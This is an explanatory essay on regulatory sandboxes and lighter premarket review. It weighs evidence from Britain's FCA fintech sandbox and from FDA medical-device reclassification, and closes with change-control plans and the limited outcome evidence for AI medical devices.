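Liability gives firms a reason to prevent harm, but they still need to learn how a new product will behave once people use it. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm and its regulator find out earlier and on a small scale. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first one in 2015 and took its first applications in 2016. It is open to financial technology (fintech) firms, which use new technology to offer services such as payments, loans and insurance. More than 95 other regulators have since copied it, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*. Few of the sandboxes now opening for AI have a comparable record, so the arguments for them rely heavily on what happened in British finance.

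### How a test works

A British firm generally needs the FCA's authorisation before it can offer regulated financial services, even to a handful of trial customers. A start-up may therefore have to go through the whole process before it knows whether anyone wants its product. The sandbox makes this first step smaller. FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the procedure:

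1. The firm applies. It has to show that it will offer or support financial services in the UK, that its idea is genuinely new, that consumers stand to benefit, that it needs the sandbox and that it is ready to test.
2. If the FCA accepts the firm, a case officer explains which rules apply and helps to design the test.
3. A firm without authorisation applies for a restricted one, which limits things like the number or type of customers. The FCA can also waive some of its rules, give formal guidance or promise in writing not to take enforcement action.
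4. The firm and the FCA agree on safeguards, including an exit plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.
5. The firm tests the product on real customers, originally within a six-month period, while the FCA supervises.
6. The firm submits a final report. It can then seek full authorisation, change the product or give up.

Laka, a start-up that insures bicycles, went through this whole process. Its customers pay at the end of each month, and the price depends on the claims Laka settled that month, so a month with many thefts could mean a large bill. The FCA first gave Laka an informal view of which rules applied, which Laka used to apply for a restricted authorisation. For the test, Laka capped the monthly premium so that customers always knew the most they could owe. It now has full authorisation and sells the insurance on a larger scale, according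 to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019).

Other tests needed different safeguards. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95 per cent of its value, interest-free. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case it had to make those loans. When firms tested automated financial advice, a qualified adviser usually checked the software's recommendations.

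The rules mostly still applied in Britain's sandbox, although people often describe sandboxes as places where they don't. The FCA's most common tool was the restricted authorisation, and firms had to meet the conditions for getting one, scaled to the size of the test. Start-ups that wanted to act as insurers often failed to meet these requirements and had to work through an established insurer instead. Other firms had to change their plans because banks refused them accounts, a problem the sandbox could do little to fix.

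### Who got in

In the first two cohorts, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50. Of those, 41 ran tests and nine did not, because of problems such as failing to secure a partner. By the end of 2023 the FCA had received 629 applications and accepted 172, or 27 per cent. It stopped admitting firms in fixed cohorts in 2021 and now takes applications at any time, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation* reports that applications to the sandbox and the FCA's separate guidance service, Innovation Pathways, rose by 49 per cent to 194 in 2025.

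The FCA's own early results looked good. About 90 per cent of the firms that completed tests in the first cohort continued towards a wider launch. Around a third of the firms that tested made significant changes to their business model before a wider launch. About two years later, 76 per cent of the first-cohort firms that had tested were still active, compared with 57 per cent of the applicants the FCA had rejected.

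Selection effects could explain much of that gap, since the FCA picked firms that were ready to launch and the 76 per cent figure excludes firms that never managed to test. The FCA conceded in 2019 that it could not know how the firms would have done without its help.

### Did participants raise more money?

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) used records of investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019 to follow 56 firms from the first five cohorts. It compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. The FCA chose both groups, so its preference for promising firms can't easily explain a difference between them.

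Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital, or roughly $700,000, after entering the sandbox than firms still waiting to enter. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose from 6.1 per cent to about 9.2 per cent. If each quarter were independent of the others, the chance of raising money at least once in two years would rise from about 40 per cent to 54. The results were almost the same when they compared 54 of the firms with 158 that never entered, matched on characteristics such as age, industry and location.

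The two headline figures are hard to reconcile, though. If firms raised money 50 per cent more often and the average deal stayed the same size, total capital would also rise by about 50 per cent. For it to rise by only 15 per cent, the average deal would have to shrink by almost a quarter.

A more likely explanation is the way Cornelli and colleagues calculated the 15 per cent. Firms raised nothing in about 94 per cent of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so they added 1 to every amount before taking logs. This makes the estimate depend on the units. Going from nothing to $1 million counts as an increase of 0.69 in the log if the amounts are in millions of dollars, but 13.8 if they are in dollars. Two other methods, which treat the zeros differently, also gave a positive effect, so the effect probably is positive. But the change in the chance of raising money is easier to trust than the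 15 per cent.

A subtler selection effect may remain. The FCA admits firms that are ready to test, and a firm that is about to launch is also likely to be looking for investors. Firms in later cohorts may have been at an earlier stage. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that early entrants were already pulling ahead in funding before they entered, but their funding might still have jumped at launch without the sandbox.

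*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, also reports that entering the sandbox significantly increased firms' survival rates and patenting. This is better evidence on survival than the FCA's comparison with rejected applicants. However, a firm can patent a lot and survive for years without its product being better or safer for customers.

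### What investors were responding to

Cornelli and colleagues found evidence that sandboxes attract investors both by giving them information about firms and by lowering the firms' regulatory costs.

If sandboxes help firms by giving investors information, the firms investors know least about should gain the most. Younger and smaller firms gained more than older and larger ones, and the effect on venture capital deals was about twice that on other deals. Firms also attracted more first-time investors after entering a sandbox. The share of American investors rose, which fits this explanation because they are further away and know less about British start-ups. However, the rise for foreign investors as a whole was not statistically significant.

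Most of the extra money came soon after entry. When Cornelli and colleagues left out the first two quarters after entry, the effect shrank, and when they left out the first four, it was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that acceptance works as a certificate of quality. But a test took up to six months, so many investors must have invested before seeing the final results, based more on a firm's admission to the test than on its success in it.

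That is a little worrying, because the FCA does not select firms for their commercial prospects. Investors may think its approval means more than it does, as buyers apparently did with ISO 9000 certificates.

The main evidence that the sandbox helped firms by lowering their regulatory costs is that firms whose chief executive had a legal background gained less from it. Presumably they had less need for a case officer to explain the rules. But the result would be the same if investors already trusted these firms to obey the law, so it also fits the explanation that the sandbox helped by giving investors information about firms.

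If the main benefit is advice, a regulator could give it without running live tests. If the main benefit is the certificate, it depends on the regulator turning most applicants away, and some of the money that admitted firms raised might otherwise have gone to the firms it rejected.

### Did other firms gain or lose?

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied both participants and their competitors. They matched each sandbox firm to a fast-growing firm that started in the same industry and year. In the 38 pairs whose fundraising they examined, the sandbox firms raised money in 17.4 per cent of quarters and the others in 12.8 per cent. But the sandbox firms had raised money in 19.6 per cent of quarters before they entered, and did so in 16.2 per cent afterwards. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mostly selects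 better firms and find no evidence that it improves them.

This seems to contradict Cornelli and colleagues, who found a clear gain after entry. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the difference may come partly from how each study accounts for firms' age and location. Their sample is also small. After adjusting for such factors, they estimate that entry lowered the chance of raising money in a quarter by 0.9 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. Cornelli and colleagues' estimate, a rise of 3.1 points, is well within that range, so the second study neither confirms nor refutes the first.

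Hellmann and colleagues' more original finding is that when a start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of the existing firms outside the sandbox raised money after a year. One possible reason is that firms can copy the regulatory part of an innovation. For example, an early British crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could show they understood the risks by completing short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a similar platform then knew that the FCA would probably accept this, which reduced their deployment friction.

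A surge of interest in one technology could produce the same pattern. Of the 135 proposals that the FCA had accepted by 2019, 52 used distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. If enthusiasm for crypto was growing, crypto firms might have entered the sandbox first and multiplied outside it soon afterwards, without the sandbox entries causing the later growth. Hellmann and colleagues adjust for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affect all industries at once, but neither adjustment accounts for a boom in one industry. The effects were also statistically significant in only a few of the quarters they checked.

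In the earlier study, Cornelli and colleagues assume that one firm's funding does not affect another's. If competitors also gained from the sandbox, comparing participants with them understates its benefit. If investors instead moved money from competitors to participants, the comparison overstates the benefit, and total investment may not have risen. Hellmann and colleagues' results make this second possibility less likely.

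### Two figures that need care

Supporters of sandboxes often mention that the FCA authorised firms 40 per cent faster. In the foreword to its 2019 evaluation, the FCA credits this to Innovate, its whole programme of support for new ideas. But the evidence in the detailed text covers only two kinds of firm that came through the sandbox, insurance intermediaries and payment companies. They waited about 60 per cent as long for a decision as ordinary applicants of the same kind.

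The FCA warns that the samples were small and that the figure leaves out the weeks of help firms received before they applied. For example, an ordinary application might take 20 weeks and a sandbox application 12. But if the case officer first spent 10 weeks preparing the sandbox firm, that firm waited 22 weeks in total. Ordinary applicants need time to prepare too, and sandbox firms tend to have more complicated business models, which should slow them down. Even so, the figure doesn't measure how much sooner a product reached the market.

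Some of the speed also comes from extra staff. An FCA service for new asset managers, which involves no sandbox, cut the time for a decision from 199 days to 102. The FCA attributes this to substantial work by its staff and the firms. As with American drug reviews, a better-resourced regulator is faster, and the added speed may have little to do with testing on live customers.

The other figure, Abiri's, is that participants received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. It does not appear in the FCA's 2017 report or its 2019 evaluation. In its ten-year review, the FCA instead quotes Cornelli and colleagues' figures of 15 and 50 per cent.

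A ratio like this means little unless we know who the peers were and whether a few huge deals raised the average. Suppose 20 sandbox firms and 20 peers each raise £1 million, except for one sandbox firm that raises £113 million. The sandbox firms have then raised 6.6 times as much on average, although 19 of the 20 raised the same amount as their peers. Actual fintech funding is this uneven. In Cornelli and colleagues' data, the average deal was $4.7 million and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was $27.5 million. Their estimates should replace the 6.6 because they have a known comparison group.

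### Good for firms, but for anyone else?

Hilary Allen, a law professor and longtime critic of sandboxes, argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that the evidence covers benefits to participating firms, such as funding and patents, but leaves open whether their products help anyone else. Hellmann and colleagues did find gains outside the sandbox, which partly answers her criticism, though those gains also went to firms. More competition may eventually bring customers lower prices or better service, but neither study measured that.

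Allen also doubts that regulators learn as much as they hope to. Firms choose whether to apply, so regulators learn nothing from the sandbox about firms that already comply with the rules or that claim the rules don't cover them. A regulator that has picked and helped a firm may start to want it to succeed, and so may be slow to share bad news about it with other regulators.

Sandboxes are also expensive. Allen cites a 2019 report by a UN special advocate's working group and a Cambridge research centre, which found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. When regulators tried testing across borders, 38 firms applied and only two reached live tests. Advice alone might achieve much of the benefit for less money. By the end of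 2023 the FCA had accepted 735 applications to its advice service, Innovation Pathways, more than four times as many as to the sandbox.

The FCA's figures don't show whether advice alone works as well as sandbox testing. Of the 44 start-ups that tested in the first three cohorts, 17 (39 per cent) found investors or a buyer during or after their test. Of the first 50 firms that received only direct advice, 13 (26 per cent) found investors. The sandbox looks better, but the sandbox figure includes firms that other companies bought, and the two groups contain different kinds of firm.

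Allen's main objection is that sandboxes remove protections from the public to help innovators. The campaign group Public Citizen opposes a US bill for AI sandboxes in finance on much the same grounds, as Skerry explains in *Fact Sheet*. The objection applies best to schemes that suspend rules. It is less convincing against the FCA, which mainly gave firms narrower permissions for smaller activities and sometimes demanded more than the ordinary rules did, as when it required extra capital from the home seller.

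Canada's experience supports Allen better. Allen describes research by another law professor, Douglas Sarro, on sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms there. Regulators kept platforms on special terms long after the platforms had supposedly left the sandbox. They also tended to act only when a risk resembled a familiar one from share trading, or after customers had suffered harm serious enough to attract public attention. But the study covers one country and one unusually risky product, and those customers might have lost money under the ordinary rules too.

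### What is known about safety

The main British studies do not measure whether sandbox products were safer. Cornelli et al. and Hellmann et al. measured outcomes such as funding, staff numbers and new firms. The FCA's 2017 report and 2019 evaluation give no complaint rates, customer losses or enforcement figures for firms that went through the sandbox. In 2019 the FCA said it might monitor complaints and rule breaches in future, and acknowledged that it lacked the evidence to claim that its support had made firms behave better.

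The FCA did count safeguards. Every test followed its standard ones, and one firm used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up. This suggests the FCA ran the tests carefully, but it doesn't show how customers fared. eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* counts firm failures, which also reveal little about customers, since a start-up can close without costing them anything or treat them badly while it thrives.

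There is slightly more evidence on deployed performance. The bank HSBC and the start-up Pariti tested an app with automatic savings rules, and its users saved around 20 per cent more than similar customers without it. Another firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa. Every transfer arrived within an hour, at rates between 5 and 50 per cent better than the best alternative. These results are promising, but each comes from a single test that the FCA chose to publicise, and none measures harm.

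The tests of automated advice could have produced safety data. In one test, customers received the software's recommendation immediately but were told not to act on it until a human adviser had confirmed it. Counting how often the adviser disagreed would have given an error rate before anybody acted on bad advice. The FCA's 2017 report describes this check but doesn't give an error rate. The same arrangement would suit many AI products, and the FCA has since set up separate schemes for testing AI.

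Even a well-measured test can miss rare harms, because limiting the number of customers to protect them also makes such harms harder to detect. If a product seriously harms one customer in 1,000, a test with 500 customers has about a 61 per cent chance of finding no case. If the firm then gets full authorisation and sells to 100,000 people, the product will seriously harm about 100 of them. Short tests can also miss harms that take time to appear. Six months is long enough to learn whether an app crashes or a payment goes astray, but a borrower may take years to default, and someone given bad pension advice may not find out until retirement.

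Regulators therefore need to keep counting harms after the test ends. Utah's sandbox for legal services has published complaint rates, which come much closer to measuring safety than a list of safeguards does. But complaints can understate harm, because clients often can't tell that legal advice was bad, and those who can may not bother to complain. A low rate could also mean that the sandbox firms handle simpler work, such as filling in standard forms, so their rates should be compared with those of ordinary lawyers doing the same work.

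The FCA could use Cornelli and colleagues' method to compare firms that went through the sandbox with similar firms authorised in the ordinary way. It would measure complaints and losses per customer instead of money raised.

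## What happened when medical device review was relaxed?

The FCA published few figures on how sandbox customers fared. The records for medical devices are better, because American manufacturers must report serious injuries and deaths to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since the 1980s, the FDA has moved hundreds of types of device into a lower risk class, which removes part of their premarket review. Researchers can therefore study how lighter review affected both innovation and product safety.

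### Three classes of device

The FDA sorts devices into more than 5,000 generic types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and assigns each type to one of three classes:

| Class | Examples | Usual route to market | Share of device codes | Average cost of FDA requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressors, hospital beds | Register the facility | 41% | No estimate |
| II (moderate risk) | Digital mammography machines, spinal fusion devices | 510(k) clearance | 56% | $24 million |
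| III (high risk) | Pacemakers | Premarket approval | 2% | $75 million |

For a 510(k), the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which rarely requires a clinical trial. For premarket approval, the maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, generally with clinical trials. A markedly new device starts in Class III because there is nothing to compare it with, but since 1997 makers have been able to request a lower class through a route called De Novo.

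The cost figures Rogers cites come from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms. The survey also found that a 510(k) delays a product by ten months on average. The firms reported their own costs, and any that wanted lighter review had a reason to report high ones. The survey's lead author, Makower, is an inventor and entrepreneur as well as a Stanford professor. Firms would also spend some of this money even if the law didn't require it, since doctors may refuse to implant an untested device. Moving a device from Class III to Class II therefore probably saves less than the $51 million difference between the two averages.

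### How Rogers compared devices

Rogers used difference-in-differences to study what happened after the FDA lowered a device type's class. The FDA did this in different years for different devices, which can bias the method's usual estimates. For example, it announced the change for soft contact lenses in 1994 and for digital mammography in 2010. An analysis that pools all the changes may use contact lenses as a comparison for mammography, because their class did not change in 2010. But if the 1994 change is still causing lens patents to grow by five a year, the estimated effect on mammography will be five patents a year too small.

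Rogers avoids this by building a separate dataset for each change, with only the affected device type and suitable comparisons, and then analysing all the datasets together. This is called a stacked design. Rogers tried three kinds of comparison:

- device types with similar numbers of patents and other outcomes in the previous five years, which Rogers prefers
- types with a similar medical use, such as extended-wear lenses for daily-wear ones
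- types that the FDA moved to a lower class only much later

The main analysis of moves from Class III to Class II covers 12 device types. It leaves out moves that companies had asked for, because patents on those devices jumped in the year of the announcement. That may be because firms petition when they have new products ready. The timing of the other moves seems to have depended more on bureaucracy than on technology. The decision on contact lenses took about ten years, partly because the key evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications.

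These are the results with Rogers's preferred comparison, as yearly averages for each device type:

| Outcome | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: effect | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35 (not significant) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 | – | – |
| New firms patenting | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |
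| Reports of hospitalisation | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.89 (weak evidence) | 0.21 | −0.43 (weak evidence) |

### From Class III to Class II

Moving a device from Class III to Class II raised patents by about 140 per cent and submissions of new devices by about 315 per cent. Other patents cited the new patents more often, so the increase was not made up only of trivial ones. Rogers found no sign that inventors had switched from working on closely related devices.

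Firms with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, and the most experienced by about 50 per cent. As with the GDPR, the rules seem to have burdened inexperienced firms most.

Submissions jumped immediately, while patents rose gradually. Rogers suggests that some firms already had finished products waiting or were selling them in Europe. Part of the early gain therefore came from lower deployment friction, and the new inventions came later.

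Rogers concludes that severe adverse events did not increase. The combined count of serious events did rise, but not by a statistically significant amount. Reports of hospitalisation rose significantly in the preferred comparison, and by about the same amount in the other two, though with wider margins of error. With only 12 device types, a real increase in harm could easily fail to reach significance, so the safety result is closer to "unclear" than to "no change".

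The increase in reports doesn't necessarily mean the devices became more dangerous. About four times as many new devices reached the FDA each year, so more patients were probably using them. Measuring harm per use requires knowing how often doctors used each device, but Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to insurance records.

In a rough cost-benefit calculation, Rogers weighs extra deaths against the value of new patents. The calculation includes about one extra death a year for each device type, with a margin of error from slightly fewer deaths to 2.4 more. At $10 million per death, this costs $10.8 million a year, against new patents worth $32 million. Rogers counts only a fifth of the patents' market value as a gain to society and treats the rest as business taken from competitors. Matthew Fiedler, a health policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, responded to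 an earlier draft in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*. Fiedler asked whether a fifth is the right share and whether research costs should be subtracted from it. He also pointed out that the devices the FDA moved are very different from others in Class III, so the results may not apply to those.

### From Class II to Class I

When the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I, the number of new firms patenting rose by 72 per cent. Rogers had to measure entry through patents because most makers of Class I devices don't submit anything to the FDA, so some of these firms may never have sold a device. The rise in patents overall is less certain. It was not significant in the preferred comparison, and it almost vanished when Rogers counted only non-drug health patents.

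Rogers also reports that the price of outpatient procedures using these devices fell by 32 per cent. That figure is a fall of 0.32 in the logarithm of the price, which means the price itself fell by about 27 per cent. For this estimate, an AI model matched devices to procedures. When Rogers used matches by professional medical coders instead, the fall was about 13 per cent. The larger estimate also rests on only 15 device types, ten of which are for blood or other laboratory tests. If insurers began paying less for laboratory tests in those years for some other reason, the method could wrongly attribute that fall to the FDA's decision.

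The safety results are more surprising. Reports of hospitalisation were 61 to 71 per cent lower than Rogers would otherwise have expected, and reports of death were perhaps 40 to 70 per cent lower. Device types became roughly twice as likely to have at least one new patent that mentioned safety. If these results are right, dropping a review increased innovation and competition, lowered prices and made devices safer.

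### Did the devices change, or only the records?

Hospitalisation reports rose for both groups of devices, but rose by less for those the FDA had moved to Class I. The fall of 1.77 reports a year is relative to the other group, so it can be larger than the 0.14 reports a year that a device type started with.

Fiedler noticed that the number of reports in the FDA's database rose partly because the database had started to cover more sources. It added reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, the same year the FDA moved many devices to Class I.

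This could create a false safety gain. Suppose hospital beds always caused one serious injury a year and the comparison devices always caused three. The old database missed so many injuries that it showed about 0.1 a year for both, so the two looked like a good match. Once the database included manufacturers' reports, it showed one a year for beds and three for the comparison devices. A difference-in-differences estimate would then be that the move to Class I prevented two injuries a year, although neither device's injury rate had changed.

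Fiedler suggested restricting the analysis to the kinds of reports that the database had collected throughout. The later version of Rogers's study nearly does this by leaving out manufacturers' reports, and serious events still fall. For the 15 device types with insurance records, Rogers also divides serious events by the number of procedures, and the fall is, if anything, clearer.

Recalls, in which a firm withdraws or corrects a faulty product, provide a check that doesn't depend on the injury database. About seven years after the change, the devices moved to lighter review began to have fewer recalls than similar devices, and eventually they had about half as many. But the recall data begin in 2000, after the main changes in 1996 and 1998, so they can't show whether the two groups had similar recall rates beforehand.

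Injury reports also don't establish that the device caused the harm, and they miss many incidents. Serious events are better covered because manufacturers must report them by law. The evidence makes a real improvement in safety fairly likely, but its size is very uncertain.

### Was it the threat of lawsuits?

Rogers's first explanation is that firms took more care because they had lost a legal defence. In the 1990s, makers of Class II devices could often defeat a lawsuit by showing that the FDA had cleared the device. Class I devices have no clearance, so their makers could not use this defence.

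If lawsuits were the reason, large firms should have improved more than small ones, which can escape a big claim through bankruptcy. Rogers found that they did. The chance of a safety-related patent rose by more than 150 per cent at the largest firms and by less at smaller ones, and serious events fell more at large firms than at small ones. These results cover only publicly traded firms, so even the small ones are larger than a typical start-up.

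The second test came in 2015, when the FDA moved more than 200 other device types from Class II to Class I. Most of their makers had already lost the defence through court rulings, so their liability hardly changed. Rogers found no significant change in serious events or recalls. The liability explanation predicts this result, but so does Fiedler's, because the database was not adding a major new source of reports in 2015.

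The timing of the court rulings also makes it hard to attribute the fall in reports of life-threatening events to greater liability. The Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices in 1996, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, so devices that stayed in Class II lost much of it as well. Yet reports fell even in comparison with devices that stayed in Class II until 2019, although both groups faced greater liability.

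Liability may also have limited the gain in innovation after the 1990s changes. In the first two years, the number of new firms patenting rose by only 14 per cent, which was not statistically significant. It nearly doubled within two years of the 2015 changes. One reading is that the extra liability in the 1990s made devices safer but put off some new firms, which would be an ordinary trade-off between safety and innovation.

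If Rogers's explanation is right, a safe harbour could remove the pressure that made devices safer. A 510(k) mainly shows that a device resembles an older one, yet in the 1990s a firm could use it to escape a lawsuit. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, judged the 510(k) insufficient to assure safety. A law that shielded AI developers from lawsuits in return for meeting a similarly weak requirement would repeat that arrangement. Dropping premarket review and adding a safe harbour at the same time would be riskier still, since a firm would have little to fear from either the regulator or the courts.

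The FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, which speeds up the development and review of promising devices for serious conditions, raises the same issue. The law article *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation* (2026) proposes reducing these devices' protection from lawsuits and having the FDA supervise them more closely. Rogers suggests requiring liability insurance for small firms that could not pay a large claim.

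### Was it the age of the technology?

Rogers's second explanation is that regulators and firms already understood how these devices fail. Premarket tests of a new device may reveal some problems that nobody had thought of. After decades of use, most of the problems are known and standards cover them, so another review adds little.

To test this, Rogers worked out how old each device type was when the FDA changed its class, counting from the first patent, clinical study or FDA submission. Rogers then checked whether age predicted the change in the share of injury reports that were serious. On average, moving a device type from Class III to Class II harmed safety if it was younger than about 30 years and improved safety if it was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the effect changed from harmful to beneficial at about 63 years.

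When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, the results were better for older devices. The share of reports that were serious would rise by about 5 percentage points for a device moved at 20 years old and fall by about 5 points for one moved at 40, an improvement of about half a point for each extra year of age. This estimate comes from 25 device types, including some that companies had asked the FDA to move.

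The 63-year threshold is much less reliable. Each extra year improved the result by only about 0.03 percentage points, so an error of 0.3 points in the estimated effect would shift the threshold by ten years. Rogers also used an AI model to date most of the devices. Its dates agreed fairly well, but not perfectly, with a sample Rogers checked by hand.

More than 80 per cent of current Class III device types are over 30 years old, and a quarter of Class II types are over 63. Rogers regards these as possible candidates for lighter review, but age alone isn't enough evidence that a device can safely move to a lower class. The FDA chose the devices in the study because it thought they carried less risk than others in their class, and it may have had good reasons for not moving others that were just as old.

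### What premarket trials are worth for a new device

For newer and riskier devices, the evidence supports more testing. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) studied coronary stents (small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery) from 2004 to 2013. European certifiers checked only whether a stent was safe. The FDA also required evidence that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial.

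European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 for American doctors, and stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But European doctors had less published evidence about them. Only 20 per cent of the stents sold only in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85 per cent of those the FDA had approved. Where there was a published trial, the average number of patients was 280 for the European stents and 1,313 for the American ones. If a stent fails in 10 per cent of patients, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points in a trial of 280 patients and about 1.6 in a trial of 1,313.

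To find out whether doctors valued this information, Grennan and Town looked at European hospitals while some of their stents were going through American trials. Use of those stents increased and became steadier over time, as it would if doctors were learning which ones worked, while use of other stents did neither. The stents in American trials seemed better from the start, which is a selection effect, but doctors were at first about equally unsure about both groups, so the later difference probably came from the trials.

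Grennan and Town then estimated how much testing would most benefit patients and firms overall, after allowing for the cost of trials and the delay. The best policy required trials at least 16 months longer than Europe's, and the FDA's actual policy was statistically indistinguishable from it. Town told Knowledge at Wharton that this surprised them, because they had expected the FDA to be too strict. Europe also gained from American trials without paying for them. If the FDA had required only as much testing as Europe, European patients and firms would have been about 6 per cent worse off.

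This is some of the best evidence that premarket review can improve how well products perform in use, by helping doctors choose ones that work. It is weaker evidence about safety, because both regions checked that stents were safe, so Grennan and Town could not estimate what would happen if a regulator dropped that check. The benefit also came with fewer products and a longer wait.

Grennan and Town found that European hospitals learned almost nothing from using stents, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and how the patient fared. They estimate that if hospitals could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, regulators could allow stents onto the market sooner, and the total benefit would rise by 15 to 18 per cent. The actual gain would be smaller, because monitoring costs money and is rarely as informative as a randomised trial.

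These results are compatible with Rogers's. Stents were improving quickly and doctors were unsure which were best, so they could learn a lot from a trial. By the 1990s, there was little left to learn from a review of ventilator tubing.

### Why the first firm waits longest

Part of the delay in premarket review is unrelated to how much evidence the regulator requires. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first firm to bring a new type of high-risk device to market spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in approval than firms that followed with similar devices. This implies about 28 months for the first firm and 21 for the others. Stern estimated that the delay accounted for at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

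The extra time had little to do with how novel the technology was. It more likely arose because the FDA and the first firm have to work out together what evidence to collect. Later firms can copy the answer, so firms have a reason to let somebody else go first.

Published guidance seems to speed up approval. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from Smith School of Business, reports that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months, after the FDA explained what it wanted to see for nine kinds of device. Some of that drop may have come from the FDA's growing experience with these devices. Still, clearer instructions can save months without lowering the standard of evidence. Patients benefit if they get an equally safe device sooner, but these figures measure approval times, not injuries.

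### Updating an AI device without a new review

Makers can improve AI devices, unlike stents, after selling them. Under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new FDA review, so a developer might leave an inferior model in hospitals because replacing it would take too long.

Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. The maker can then release any update without a new review, as long as it stays within the plan.

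Suppose an AI tool looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It finds 90 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 15 per cent of healthy X-rays. Under its plan, an update works like this:

1. The maker retrains the model on X-rays from more hospitals, without changing what the tool is for.
2. It tests the new model on X-rays that it did not use for training, including 800 that show a collapsed lung.
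3. The new model must beat the old 90 per cent by more than the margin of error, with no more false alarms than before. It must also find at least 88 per cent of collapsed lungs on each kind of X-ray machine.
4. If the model meets every condition, the maker releases it and tells hospitals what has changed. If it doesn't, the maker keeps the old model or asks the FDA for a new review.

The new model finds 744 of the 800 collapsed lungs, or 93 per cent. The margin of error is about 1.8 points, so the model's true rate is probably at least 91 per cent, which meets the first condition. With only 200 cases, the margin would be 3.5 points, and a result of 93 per cent would not be enough.

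But 100 of the 800 X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients who are too ill to move. The new model finds only 84 of those. It therefore fails even though it is better on average, and the maker has to fix the problem before releasing it. A plan with only an overall target would have allowed this update, which would have harmed some of the sickest patients.

A model could also pass by luck. A new model that is no better than the old one has about a 2.5 per cent chance of beating it by more than the margin of error. If the maker tries 20 such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. A good plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh X-rays for each one.

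With conditions like these, a plan could improve both deployed performance and product safety, because patients get a better model months earlier and the maker still has to test it. But a plan can't cover changes nobody foresaw. A model can also get worse without any update if a hospital buys new machines or begins to treat different patients, so the maker has to keep measuring the model's performance to notice the decline.

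### What is known about AI devices already in use

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. About three quarters of the devices listed by the end of 2025 were for radiology. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that many other specialties that treat large numbers of patients had few AI devices.

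There is far less evidence on what these devices do for patients. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and medical journals for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths, illness or return visits to hospital.

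These numbers probably understate the evidence somewhat. A search can miss a study that uses a different product name, and makers also test devices on stored images without registering a trial. Deaths are also not a sensible measure for some devices, such as software that sharpens a scan. But good results in a developer's own tests can mislead, as they did with Epic's sepsis system. Fewer than 1 per cent of AI devices in Lunde's search had a published trial, compared with 85 per cent of FDA-approved stents, though stents are riskier and face stricter review.

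*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This may be because testing catches faults, but makers may also test some kinds of device more than others. A recall can also be for something minor, and a device that few hospitals use may never be recalled because nobody has noticed its faults.

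### Are AI devices mature enough for lighter review?

Few AI devices are old enough, by Rogers's measure, to move to a lower class. Most reach the market through a 510(k), so they are already in Class II and would have to meet the 63-year threshold for a move to Class I. The FDA's record of AI devices covers only about 30 years. Some types would be older if counted from the first research paper or patent, but hardly any could reach 63 years.

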